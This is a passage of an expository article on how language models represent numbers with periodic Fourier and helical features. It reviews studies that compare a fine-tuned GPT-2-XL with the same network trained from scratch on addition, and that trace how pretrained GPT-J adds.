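# Reuse of pretrained Fourier and helical number features when language models are fine-tuned on arithmetic

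## Periodic number features and what fine-tuning could do to them

Language models trained on ordinary text represent numbers partly as waves. Each number has a vector inside the model, and some components of that vector rise and fall at regular intervals as the number increases. One component alternates between odd and even numbers, another repeats every five numbers, and another every ten. Researchers call these components Fourier features, after the mathematics of splitting a signal into waves. Together with a component that grows with the number, they arrange the vectors in a shape like a helix.

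In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2-XL, a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, on addition and found that it used Fourier features. The same network trained on the same sums from random weights showed none. There are several possible explanations for this difference. The pretrained model may already have been able to add, unreliably, and fine-tuning improved the skill. It may have had only a well-organised set of number vectors and learned to add from there. Or pretraining may matter less than how the task presents the numbers.

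### How a model gets from text to an answer

A program called a tokenizer splits a language model's input into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or numbers. Tokenizers differ in how they split numbers. Llama 3's has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, GPT-2-XL's has one for each number up to 520, and Gemma 2's splits every number into digits. So 15 + 93 = 108 is single-token addition for Llama 3 and GPT-2-XL, where each number is one token, and multi-token addition for Gemma 2.

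The model begins by looking up each token's embedding, a learned vector. This vector starts off the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, to which every layer then adds its output. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the stream is 4,096 numbers wide. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, which is how anything about the 15 reaches the place where the answer has to appear. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and applies a nonlinear function to the vector there. In symbols, the stream after layer ℓ is

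h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ).

Because layers only add to the stream, researchers can examine what a single attention or MLP layer contributed by looking at its output. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an output matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. On an addition problem, the model's answer is the number whose token has the highest logit.

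In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights so that it predicts the next token better. Nobody designs the internal features that result. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain them as a by-product of training, which tends to produce a direction in the model's vector space that separates two kinds of context if telling them apart improves the predictions.

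Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on a narrower set of examples, such as a few tens of thousands of sums. It can change every weight or, to save computing resources, use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Training from scratch uses the same architecture and sums but starts from random weights. Comparing the two shows what pretraining contributed, if the runs are otherwise alike.

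### What a peak at period T means

Put the embeddings of all the single-token numbers in order: e(0), e(1), e(2) and so on up to e(N−1). Any one coordinate, followed along this list, is a sequence of N values, much like a sound recording with one sample per integer. The discrete Fourier transform splits such a sequence into waves. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, who work with the thousand number tokens of the Llama 3 tokenizer, write it as

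F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), summed over n = 0, …, N−1,

for the frequencies ν = 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on. The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine of frequency ν. F(ν) therefore measures how strongly the embeddings follow a wave that completes ν cycles per step, wherever in its cycle the wave starts. Squaring the result and adding up over all coordinates gives a single power for each frequency. The period is 1/ν, so with N = 1,000 the hundredth frequency belongs to a wave that repeats every ten numbers.

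A peak at period T means that the power at frequency 1/T is clearly higher than at neighbouring frequencies. It shows that the vectors of numbers T apart have something in common, averaged over the whole range. A peak at 10 corresponds to the units digit, a peak at 2 to odd and even, and a peak at 5 to the remainder on division by 5. Zhou and colleagues also found a peak at 2.5 in GPT-2-XL's embeddings. A wave of period 2.5 repeats every five numbers, so it is an overtone of the period-5 pattern and carries information about the same remainder.

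The Fourier transform measures only frequencies that are multiples of 1/N, where N is the number of integers in the sample, so the choice of N can affect which peaks appear. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a period-2 peak in GPT-J's number vectors when they used 360 integers but not when they used 361. A peak is also an average over the sample, so it can be strong even when individual numbers are far from the pattern.

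The same method works on logits, which also have one value per number. A wave of period 2 in the logits raises the values of either all the even candidates or all the odd ones.

### The generalized helix

To describe the periodic and the growing components at once, Kantamneni and Tegmark model the vector for a number a as

h(a) = C·B(a), where B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] with one cosine and one sine for each of T = 2, 5, 10, 100.

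B(a) contains nine values computed from a, which are the number itself and four cosine–sine pairs. The matrix C is the same for every number. Its nine columns are directions in the model's vector space, which Kantamneni and Tegmark estimate by linear regression. If the formula holds, nine known functions of a account for most of what a vector of several thousand coordinates contributes to addition.

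With one period, the cosine and sine trace a circle while the linear term moves the point steadily along an axis, which produces an ordinary helix. With four periods, four circles share one axis. This shape can't be visualized directly, so it is called a "generalized helix". At T = 2, the sine is zero for every whole number, so that circle reduces to two opposite points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

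Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods partly from GPT-J's spectrum, where 2, 5 and 10 stood out, and partly as a modelling decision. They were more cautious about long periods, and included T = 100 both because its component was large and because they expected a base-10 number system to produce that period.

The period-100 circle alone gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position, so it is unclear why the model keeps four circles. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article from the interpretability company Goodfire, leaves the question open but guesses that small circles supply the precision that large ones lack. On the period-100 circle, consecutive numbers such as 16, 17 and 18 are hard to distinguish because they are spaced only 3.6° apart. On the period-2 circle, 17 is directly opposite both 16 and 18.

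### Adding 15 and 93 by angles

The number a sits at an angle of 360° × a/T on a circle of period T. Full turns make no difference, so the angle depends only on the residue, the remainder a mod T. Adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles.

Zhou and colleagues use "Put together 15 and 93" as their running example. At T = 10 each step is worth 36°. The number 15 lands at 540°, which is 180° after one full turn, and 93 lands at 3,348°, which is 108° after nine. The angles add up to 288°, or eight steps, so the answer ends in 8. The other periods work the same way:

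| Period T | Angle of 15 | Angle of 93 | Sum of angles | Residue of the answer | Candidates from 104 to 113 that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180° | 108° | 288° | 8 | 108 |
| 5 | 0° | 216° | 216° | 3 | 108, 113 |
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | 0 (even) | 104, 106, 108, 110, 112 |

Residues alone do not determine the answer, because 98 and 118 fit all three rows as well as 108 does. The model also needs a rough estimate of the sum's size, which the linear term and the slow waves can provide. If they place the sum somewhere from 104 to 113, only 108 fits. A window of ten consecutive integers is narrow enough, as long as it contains the right answer, because exactly one of them ends in 8. Period 10 is not strictly necessary, since residue 3 at period 5 leaves 108 and 113 in this window, and evenness rules out 113.

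If a model gets the residues right but estimates the size poorly, its answer is off by a multiple of ten. If it estimates the size well but gets the residues wrong, its answer is close but incorrect, such as 107 or 109 instead of 108. The type of error can therefore suggest whether the model lacks accurate residues or a good estimate of size.

A network stores coordinates, and it has to work with the cosine and sine of each angle. Two identities from school trigonometry do the job:

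cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

At period 10, the number 15 has the coordinates (−1, 0) and 93 has (−0.309, 0.951). The angle-addition identities combine these into (0.309, −0.951), the point at 288°.

To read off the answer, the model can then compute, for each candidate c, cos(2π(a + b − c)/T), which is largest when c has the right residue mod T. For a fixed c, this is a weighted sum of the two coordinates, so the output matrix can calculate it directly and add up the results for several periods. With periods 2, 5 and 10, the correct answer, 108, scores 3, while 107 and 109 score about 0.12. But 98 and 118 also score 3. Adding the period-100 wave puts 108 ahead of those two by only 0.19 out of a total of 4, so the last step depends heavily on information about the answer's approximate size.

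The middle step is the hard one because the identities multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, while the residual stream only adds. Adding the vectors for 15 and 93 gives a point at 144°, halfway between their two angles, but 108 should be at 288°. Some nonlinear part of the network has to produce the correct angle.

This account of addition comes from much smaller networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. They found that it placed its inputs on circles at five key frequencies, combined them using these identities and converted the result into logits. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the Clock algorithm, because it is how we work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at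 1. Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed that pretrained language models add in the same way, although they could not isolate the step where the identities would apply.

### Checking for a feature, and checking for its use

A Fourier peak is one sign of a periodic feature, but a linear probe is a stricter test. The researcher freezes the model, collects its number vectors and trains a linear classifier to predict n mod T from them. For T = 10, the classifier computes ten weighted sums of the coordinates, one for each possible units digit, and picks the digit with the largest sum. The researcher then scores the classifier on held-out numbers. If the numbers lie on a clean circle of period 10, a good probe must exist, because the cosine score from the previous section is such a weighted sum. When a probe succeeds, the vectors have mod-T separability.

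Raw accuracy is a poor way to compare probes, since guessing gets half the answers right at T = 2 and a tenth of them at T = 10. Fu and colleagues therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

A kappa of 0% means chance accuracy and 100% means perfect accuracy, whatever the period. An accuracy of 55% is a kappa of 10% for odd versus even, which is little better than chance, and 50% for the units digit, which indicates a fair amount of information about the digit.

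Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, and the rest of the model might ignore it. Researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing its internal vectors. In activation patching, they copy a vector from one run of the model into another and see what changes. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for example, run the model on a + b, save the vector at a, insert it into a run on a different sum a′ + b, and measure how far the logit for the original answer rises. They can also replace the real vector with the helix formula's approximation to test whether those nine functions carry the information the model needs. Researchers can also edit the feature itself. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes training probes for periodic features on addition in Llama-3.1-8B and then using them to change the model's answers on other, cyclic tasks.

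### Three views of fine-tuning

A model can inherit number features without inheriting a way to add. The features are the positions of the numbers on their circles, and the attention and MLP layers still have to compute the position of the sum from the positions of the two inputs. Circles in the embeddings don't show how a model does this. Zhong and colleagues trained two small networks on the same modular addition task, and both arranged their embeddings in circles, but they used different algorithms. One used the Clock algorithm. The other used a procedure that the researchers call Pizza, which starts from the average of the two vectors (the point at 144° in the example above) and computes the answer from that average.

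How different two computations must be to count as distinct is debatable. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats Clock and Pizza as versions of a single method. Someone who accepts this view is more likely to conclude that a fine-tuned model kept its old computation than someone who compares individual neurons.

**Fine-tuning strengthens an existing computation.** On this view, the pretrained model already has the periodic features and layers that combine them into sums, perhaps only weakly or only for some prompts, and fine-tuning makes those layers more reliable. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) reports a similar result outside arithmetic. It compares one base model with three fine-tuned versions on entity tracking, the task of following what is where through a text. The base model's circuit (the components and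 connections that carry out the task) persisted in all three with the same function, and fine-tuning added more components that did the same work. If addition is similar, patching should identify largely the same layers, in the same roles, before and after fine-tuning.

**Fine-tuning builds a new computation on inherited features.** On this view, pretraining supplies the number vectors and little else that matters for addition, and the layers learn to combine them during fine-tuning. Pretrained embeddings should then bring most of the benefit of pretraining even when every other weight starts out random. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) argues that researchers should study tasks on which fine-tuning substantially improves performance, since a model may build little new computation when it has little left to learn. This is a reason not to rely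 too heavily on the entity-tracking result.

**Task format and training conditions decide whether periodic features appear.** Proponents of this view explain these features first by the tokenizer, the training data and the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights), and only then by pretraining. If a tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits, each token of a sum is a remainder modulo 1,000, after any carry, so the task rewards a network for tracking remainders. The task does not create this pressure when every number fits in one token, as in the GPT-2-XL experiment. If this view is right, a network with no pretraining should develop periodic features under some formats but not others. The view is compatible with either of the other two, because what a randomly initialized network learns under a given format does not determine what a pretrained network does with the features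 it already has.

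## Fine-tuned GPT-2-XL compared with the same network trained from scratch

The puzzle about inherited number features comes from two training runs that Zhou and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024. The fine-tuned GPT-2-XL reached 99.74% accuracy on sums it had not trained on, while the same network trained from scratch reached 94.44%. Most of the paper is about how the fine-tuned network adds.

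### The task and the two training recipes

Each problem is the sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 260. GPT-2-XL has a single token for each whole number up to 520, so this limit lets the network give its whole answer in one step.

*Integer tokenization is insane* (2023), a blog post that maps GPT-2's number tokens, argues that a model can't apply a normal addition procedure to 54 + 72 if each number has its own token, and must instead memorize most two- and three-digit sums. The experiment tests this claim, because a network that had only memorized its training sums would fail on new ones.

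Zhou and colleagues used five phrasings: "Total of 15 and 93", "Add together 15 and 93", "Calculate 15 + 93", "What is the sum of 15 and 93?" and "Put together 15 and 93". In the published version, each pair of numbers appears in only one phrasing. The first preprint was vaguer on this point, so a reader could suspect that test sums had also appeared in training with different phrasing.

The problems were shuffled and split into 27,400 for training, 3,420 for validation and 3,420 for testing. The total of 34,240 is close to 34,191, the number of pairs that 261 numbers can form when order doesn't matter. So the dataset probably contains each pair in only one order, and a test sum is unlikely to have appeared in training with its numbers swapped.

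Both runs used AdamW, a standard optimizer, with 16 problems per update and a learning rate that fell steadily to zero. (The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights.) Otherwise the recipes differed:

| | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | pretrained | random |
| Passes over the training set | 50 | 500 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Training time on one GPU | under 10 hours | under 3 days |
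| Test accuracy | 99.74% | 94.44% |

On 3,420 test problems, these accuracies mean about 9 wrong answers for the fine-tuned network and about 190 for the other.

### A rough answer first, then the exact one

To see how the fine-tuned network arrives at an answer, Zhou and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens. It applies the output matrix W_U to the residual stream after an earlier layer ℓ instead of the last one:

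logits after layer ℓ = W_U · h(ℓ).

The result is roughly the answer the network would give if it skipped the remaining layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the technique in *interpreting GPT*, mostly using GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide.

Between layers 20 and 30, the number with the highest logit was seldom the correct sum but often within 10 of it. Later layers corrected the remaining error. Zhou and colleagues took this as evidence that the network calculates the sum. They argued that if it were retrieving a stored answer, some layer should produce that answer directly, citing earlier work that found a single MLP layer mapping a country to its capital.

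The gradual convergence is fairly weak evidence against memorization, because *interpreting GPT* describes the same pattern on ordinary English text. The accuracy on new sums is better evidence.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other model families. In two of the models they tested, it often returned the input token in more than half the layers. Their formula also includes the normalization step before the output matrix, whereas Zhou and colleagues' formula omits that step. The lens detects only information that the output matrix can decode. The stream at layer 25 might decode to 104 while already containing the correct units digit in a form that only later layers can use. The order "rough, then exact" therefore describes when the answer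 becomes readable, and the network may begin working out the residues earlier.

### Waves in the layer outputs

Zhou and colleagues also applied the output matrix, W_U, to what each layer's MLP and attention modules add to the residual stream. The results, W_U · MLP(ℓ) and W_U · Attn(ℓ), each contain 521 values, one for every candidate from 0 to 520. Each value is the amount by which the module raises or lowers that candidate's logit.

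For "Put together 15 and 93", the MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of even numbers. The attention output in layer 40 raises the logits of numbers with the same remainder as the sum, 108, when divided by 5 and by 10. Zhou and colleagues call this sorting by remainder classification. Most MLP layers also raise the logits of numbers close to 108, whatever their last digit, and Zhou and colleagues call this approximation.

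They then use the Fourier transform to split each list into waves. The k-th wave completes k cycles over the range, so its period is 520/k. Waves with k of 50 or more, whose periods are 10.4 or less, count as high-frequency. The period-10 wave (k = 52) falls just inside this group, and the waves with periods 5, 2.5 and 2 (k = 104, 208 and 260) are well inside it. The high-frequency group therefore includes all the waves that carry the units digit and parity, but not the slower waves that indicate size.

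Averaged over the test problems and the last 15 layers, the high-frequency part of the spectrum was nearly empty except for outliers at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, which appeared in both attention and MLP outputs. Only the MLP outputs also had strong low-frequency components. The same four periods stood out when Zhou and colleagues wrote the problems in reverse Polish notation, as "15,93+", so they don't depend on English phrasing.

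For 15 + 93, the five strongest waves in the final logits add up to a curve that peaks at 108. The network's slowest wave, with a period of 520, does not peak exactly there. Its peak is hard to place precisely because a phase error of only 0.7° moves it by one number. The wave is also nearly flat at the top. One step from the peak, it has fallen by less than 0.01% of its height, whereas a wave of period 10 has fallen by 19%. The slow wave doesn't have to be exact because the faster waves make the combined peak precise.

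These spectra are harder to interpret because of how GPT-2 is built. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, the output layer shares its weights with the input embeddings. Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the embedding coordinates, and GPT-2-XL's number embeddings already have peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Replacing a layer's output with a random vector would, on average, produce logits with peaks at the same periods.

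The peaks alone don't show that a layer computes anything periodic, and Zhou and colleagues report no random-vector baseline. The positions of the waves are more informative, because layer 33 raised the even numbers for an even sum, while a random vector would be as likely to raise the odd ones. The best evidence comes from removing the waves.

### Removing the waves

Zhou and colleagues built filters that delete chosen waves from a layer's output and change the output as little as possible otherwise. For an output x, which has 1,600 coordinates, the construction has four steps:

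1. Multiply x by W_U to get the layer's 521 logits.
2. Multiply the logits by the Fourier matrix F to get the strength of every wave in them.
3. Multiply by a matrix B of zeros and ones that keeps only the entries for the unwanted waves.
4. Find the vector y closest to x for which all of these entries are zero.

In symbols, the filter minimizes ‖x − y‖² subject to B·F·W_U·y = 0. The vectors that satisfy the condition form a flat subspace of the 1,600-dimensional space, and the closest point in it is the orthogonal projection of x, just as the closest point on a floor is the one directly below. If the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, then

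y = N·Nᵀ·x.

The simplest case is a filter that removes only the period-2 wave. Its strength in the logits is the total for the even numbers minus the total for the odd numbers. That difference equals the dot product of x with a fixed vector u, which one gets by adding up the output vectors of all even numbers and subtracting those of all odd numbers. The filter takes away the part of x that lies along u:

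y = x − (u·x / u·u) · u.

Afterwards the layer gives the even and odd candidates the same total, so it no longer favours either group. The component of x perpendicular to u is unchanged.

The actual filters remove many waves at once. A low-pass filter deletes the fast waves, from number 50 up, and a high-pass filter deletes the slow ones below it. Both leave the constant component alone, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the answer. Zhou and colleagues applied each filter to all the attention outputs, to all the MLP outputs, or to both. The fine-tuned network's accuracy, which is 99.74% without a filter, changed as follows:

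| Filtered outputs | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP | 5.94% | 27.08% |
| Attention only | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLP only | 35.89% | 98.10% |

The network needs slow waves mainly in its MLP layers and fast waves mainly in its attention layers. Deleting slow waves lowers accuracy by 64 percentage points when they are removed from the MLPs, but by less than one point when they are removed from attention. Deleting fast waves lowers it by under 2 points for the MLPs and 21 for attention. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and the attention layers mainly determine its residues.

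"Mainly" is important here because the losses are not additive. Deleting the fast waves from attention lowers accuracy by 21 points and deleting them from the MLPs lowers it by 2, but deleting them from both lowers it by 73. The MLPs must therefore be able to supply much of the residue information when attention does not. Attention likewise contributes to the size estimate. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the network still gets 36% of the sums right, but this drops to 6% when attention loses them too. The preprint attributed approximation to the MLP modules "alone", and the published version corrected this to include contributions from attention.

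The errors fit this interpretation. When Zhou and colleagues removed the slow waves from the MLPs, the wrong answers were off by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, which suggests that the model still computed residues accurately but estimated the answer's size poorly. When they removed the fast waves from attention, every error was smaller than 6, which suggests the reverse.

In a related test, they kept only one wave in the outputs of all layers. With only the period-2 wave, the network's answers had the correct parity 99.59% of the time. With only the period-520 wave, fewer than 4% of its answers were correct, but the wrong ones clustered around the right sum in a bell-shaped curve.

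Part of the damage could come from the number of directions deleted. Going by the definition, the filter for fast waves can remove about 420 of the 1,600 directions in a layer's output, while the filter for slow waves removes only about 100. Zhou and colleagues report no control in which they delete the same number of unrelated directions. The directions for different waves also need not be perpendicular, and if they are not, a filter for fast waves slightly changes the slow ones too. But generic damage would not easily produce errors in exact multiples of 10, and it would not explain why the same filter is nearly harmless in one kind of layer and harmful in the other.

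### The network trained from scratch

Unlike the fine-tuned network, the network trained from scratch had no high-frequency outliers in the spectra of its number embeddings or of the logits from its last 15 layers. Zhou and colleagues saw no periodic pattern in the heatmaps of those layers. The MLP in layer 40 alone determined the prediction, whereas many layers contributed to it in the fine-tuned network.

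All of this network's answers were within 2 of the correct sum, and many of the wrong ones were off by one. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as approximation without modular addition: the network estimates the size of the sum closely but has no separate way to determine its last digit. This is plausible because the training set covers the problem densely. For a test sum such as 15 + 93, the training data probably include neighbours like 14 + 93 and 16 + 93, and a network that learned a smooth function through those points would usually give 108 and sometimes 107 or 109.

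The network trained from scratch still reaches 94.44% accuracy, much higher than the 27.08% that the fine-tuned network reaches without its fast waves. A network of this size evidently doesn't need outlier waves at periods 2, 5 and 10 to add small numbers fairly well. The fine-tuned network depends on them because it uses them in its own, more accurate method of addition.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that models trained from scratch use only low-frequency features. The spectra don't quite establish this. Suppose a layer raised the logit of 108 and left all the others unchanged. The Fourier transform of this spike would have the same strength at every frequency, so it would show no outliers. Yet filtering out the high frequencies would remove the spike. The layer-40 MLP might be doing something like this. Running the low-pass filter on the from-scratch network would distinguish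 a broad, smooth estimate from a sharp spike, but Zhou and colleagues report filter results only for the fine-tuned network.

Zhou and colleagues concluded from the comparison that pretraining is crucial for the Fourier mechanism. They argued that a model acquires periodic features in its number embeddings during pretraining, and that these features let it learn a precise method of addition. As further evidence, they reported that a smaller GPT-2 with frozen pretrained embeddings and all other weights randomly initialized also learned to use Fourier features, and that the same periods appeared in Phi-2 and GPT-J, two pretrained models that they had only prompted.

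### Multiplication and larger numbers

If the features belong to the number embeddings, a model should also use them for other arithmetic. To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on multiplication, again with five phrasings. They allowed products up to 10,000 because a limit of 520 would have left too little data. After 25 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, validation accuracy was 74.58%. The layer outputs had outliers at periods of about 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10. The 3.3 period is new, and it is an overtone of the period-10 pattern because it is about a third of 10.

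This result is harder to interpret than the one for addition because most of the products are not single tokens. *Integer tokenization is insane* finds that only 916 of the first 10,000 integers have their own token and that GPT-2 splits the rest irregularly. The tokenizer splits 2249 (13 × 173) into 2 and 249, but 2250 (45 × 50) into 22 and 50. The first token of the answer therefore differs between these two products, and a wave in the logits for that token has no simple relation to the last digit of the product.

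Here too, the shared embedding matrix would produce peaks at the familiar periods even if the network didn't use them. Zhou and colleagues describe no filtering experiment or from-scratch run for multiplication that could rule this out. The spectrum is consistent with their hypothesis that the features are used for arithmetic in general, but it is much weaker evidence than the filtering results for addition.

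The researchers name the size of the numbers as a limitation, since the single-token limit restricted them to operands up to 260. They expect other models to use Fourier features on larger numbers too, "possibly with a more complicated strategy". When a number spans several tokens, a model has to carry from one token to the next, which this experiment did not require.

### What else differed between the runs

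The two networks differ in their training settings as well as their starting weights. Training from scratch used ten times the learning rate and ten times as many passes over the data. These choices make practical sense because random weights need more training and a high learning rate can damage pretrained ones. The longer training also makes it less likely that the from-scratch network was stopped too early. But the learning rate might itself affect which solution a network finds, and Zhou and colleagues don't report training from scratch with other settings.

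They also appear to have trained the large model from scratch only once. The paper gives error bars only for the experiment with the smaller GPT-2, which they repeated with five random seeds. Later work suggests that results vary considerably between runs. When Fu and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch on single-token addition, the learned representations differed between optimizers and seeds. The missing outliers in GPT-2-XL might therefore be typical of training from scratch on this task or specific to that run. They did not release their code, although the appendix lists the main settings.

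The evidence that features are present or absent comes from spectra, an indirect measure. Fu and colleagues, who include all four people who wrote the 2024 paper, later called it unreliable to infer modular structure from a Fourier spectrum and cited that paper as an example. The filters provide independent support for the fine-tuned network, but the from-scratch network has no such second test and no linear probe for the units digit or parity.

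Finally, the comparison cannot show whether the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL inherited its method of addition or learned a new one using inherited number embeddings. It started with both pretrained embeddings and 48 pretrained layers, while the from-scratch network had neither. Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-2-XL's number embeddings before fine-tuning, but for this model they analyzed the layer outputs and applied the filters only after fine-tuning. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires knowing how a pretrained model handles addition before fine-tuning.

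## How pretrained models add before any arithmetic fine-tuning

Some language models can add two-digit numbers well without special training on arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three of them on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

These scores depend on the prompt. Kantamneni and Tegmark put an instruction such as "Output ONLY a number." before "a+b=" because the bare prompt worked much less well. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used the bare prompt with numbers up to 300, and GPT-J got 23% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 30% and Llama-3-8B 97%. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-J and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 could not do their addition problems at all until the prompt included four solved examples. A pretrained model with a low score may therefore be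 able to add but fail to recognise the task. Fine-tuning could then raise its accuracy by improving its addition or just by helping it recognise the task.

### Fitting the helix and testing it

To fit the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark collected GPT-J's residual stream at the position of the first number, a, for every a from 0 to 99. They reduced these vectors to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. They then used linear regression to predict the 100 coordinates from the helix's nine functions, and reversed the PCA to turn the predictions back into full-sized vectors. They repeated this at each layer.

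They then used activation patching to test whether the model relies on the helix, and averaged the rise in the original answer's logit over 100 pairs of prompts. They compared the helix with the real vector, with the sines and cosines alone, with the first nine principal components, and with a ninth-degree polynomial in a. At the best layer, the rises were:

| Task | Real vector | Helix | Sines and cosines only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
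|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

On addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the real vector. The nine principal components do worse, even though no other nine directions capture more of the vectors' variation. The polynomial, which can represent a number's size but not its last digit, does worst. On division, multiplication and the equation, however, the principal components do better than the helix, so GPT-J's number vectors must contain something else that these tasks need.

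Nine functions can match a hundred numbers partly by chance, so Kantamneni and Tegmark ran several controls. The helix still outperformed the principal components when they fitted it on 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. Deleting the helix's directions from the residual stream reduced GPT-J's performance about as much as deleting the whole vector.

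The fit was much better after layer 0 than in the raw token embeddings. Nikankin and colleagues also found that the first MLP is important for processing numbers in Llama-3-8B, where about 1% of its neurons are enough for arithmetic. One of these neurons is active for numbers above 100, another for numbers that end in 8. So part of a pretrained model's information about numbers is in its first layer, and an experiment that transfers only the embeddings does not transfer it.

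Adding numbers by their positions along a line is too imprecise to match GPT-J's accuracy, which may be why the model uses circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line closely to GPT-J's number vectors (R² = 0.997), then added numbers by summing their positions on the line and picking the nearest number. For answers below 100, this gave the right result less than 20% of the time, whereas GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that small deviations are enough to produce a wrong answer.

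### How GPT-J gets from two helices to one

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, with 16 attention heads each. (A head is a part of an attention layer that moves information independently of the others.) Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds in four steps:

1. It represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position, where the answer has to appear.
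3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, with some help from attention.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads convert this helix into logits.

Much of the evidence comes from comparing a component's total effect on the answer with its direct effect. Activation patching measures the total effect, which includes everything that later layers do with the component's output. Path patching isolates the direct effect by passing the changed output straight to the logits. A component that prepares information for later layers has a large total effect and a small direct one.

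Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads gave 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of these heads mainly carry the helices of a and b to the last position, and they affect the output mostly through later MLPs. Five, almost all in layers 24 to 26, take the helix for a + b from earlier MLPs and pass it to the logits. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, do some of both and are the only heads that might help create the sum.

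The MLPs matter more, and 11 of the 28 account for 95% of their combined effect. From layer 14 to layer 18, a helix for a + b fits the MLP outputs increasingly well, and most of the MLPs' effect is indirect. At layer 19 the fit gets worse and the direct effect grows, as one would expect if the model has finished computing the sum and begun converting it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also examined individual neurons. A neuron in an MLP computes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function to it, and adds a fixed output vector to the stream in proportion to the result. With about 1% of GPT-J's neurons active and the rest fixed at their average values, the model still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. For each of these 4,587 neurons, Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the weighted sum as

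N(a, b) = Σ over t = a, b, a + b of [ c(t)·t + Σ over T = 2, 5, 10, 100 of c(T,t)·cos(2π(t − d(T,t))/T) ],

where the c's are strengths and the d's shift the waves. Replacing the real values with these fitted ones preserved roughly 75% of the performance. In layers 14 to 18 the terms in a and b dominate, and from layer 19 on the terms in a + b do.

### The multiplication that nobody has isolated

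Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J multiplies the cosines and sines of the two numbers, as the Clock algorithm requires, and they list this as the main gap in their account. The nonlinear function in an MLP could perform the multiplication in many ways. For example, squaring p + q gives p² + 2pq + q², which contains the product pq. A network can spread the multiplication over many neurons, none of which computes a recognisable product by itself.

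This gap matters because the rest of the evidence also fits other methods. A model that represents answers the same way as inputs would have a helix for a + b, and it could produce that helix with the Pizza procedure or any other method. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the answer helix compelling evidence for the Clock algorithm in all three models. It is better evidence that the models compute the answer in a periodic form than that they use the trigonometric identities to do so.

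Their own results are weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, where the helix for a + b had less causal effect than in the other two models. They suspect that the cause is the model's gated MLPs. In GPT-J, each neuron depends on one weighted sum of the stream. In a gated MLP, it depends on two, which the layer multiplies together:

neuron activation = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h),

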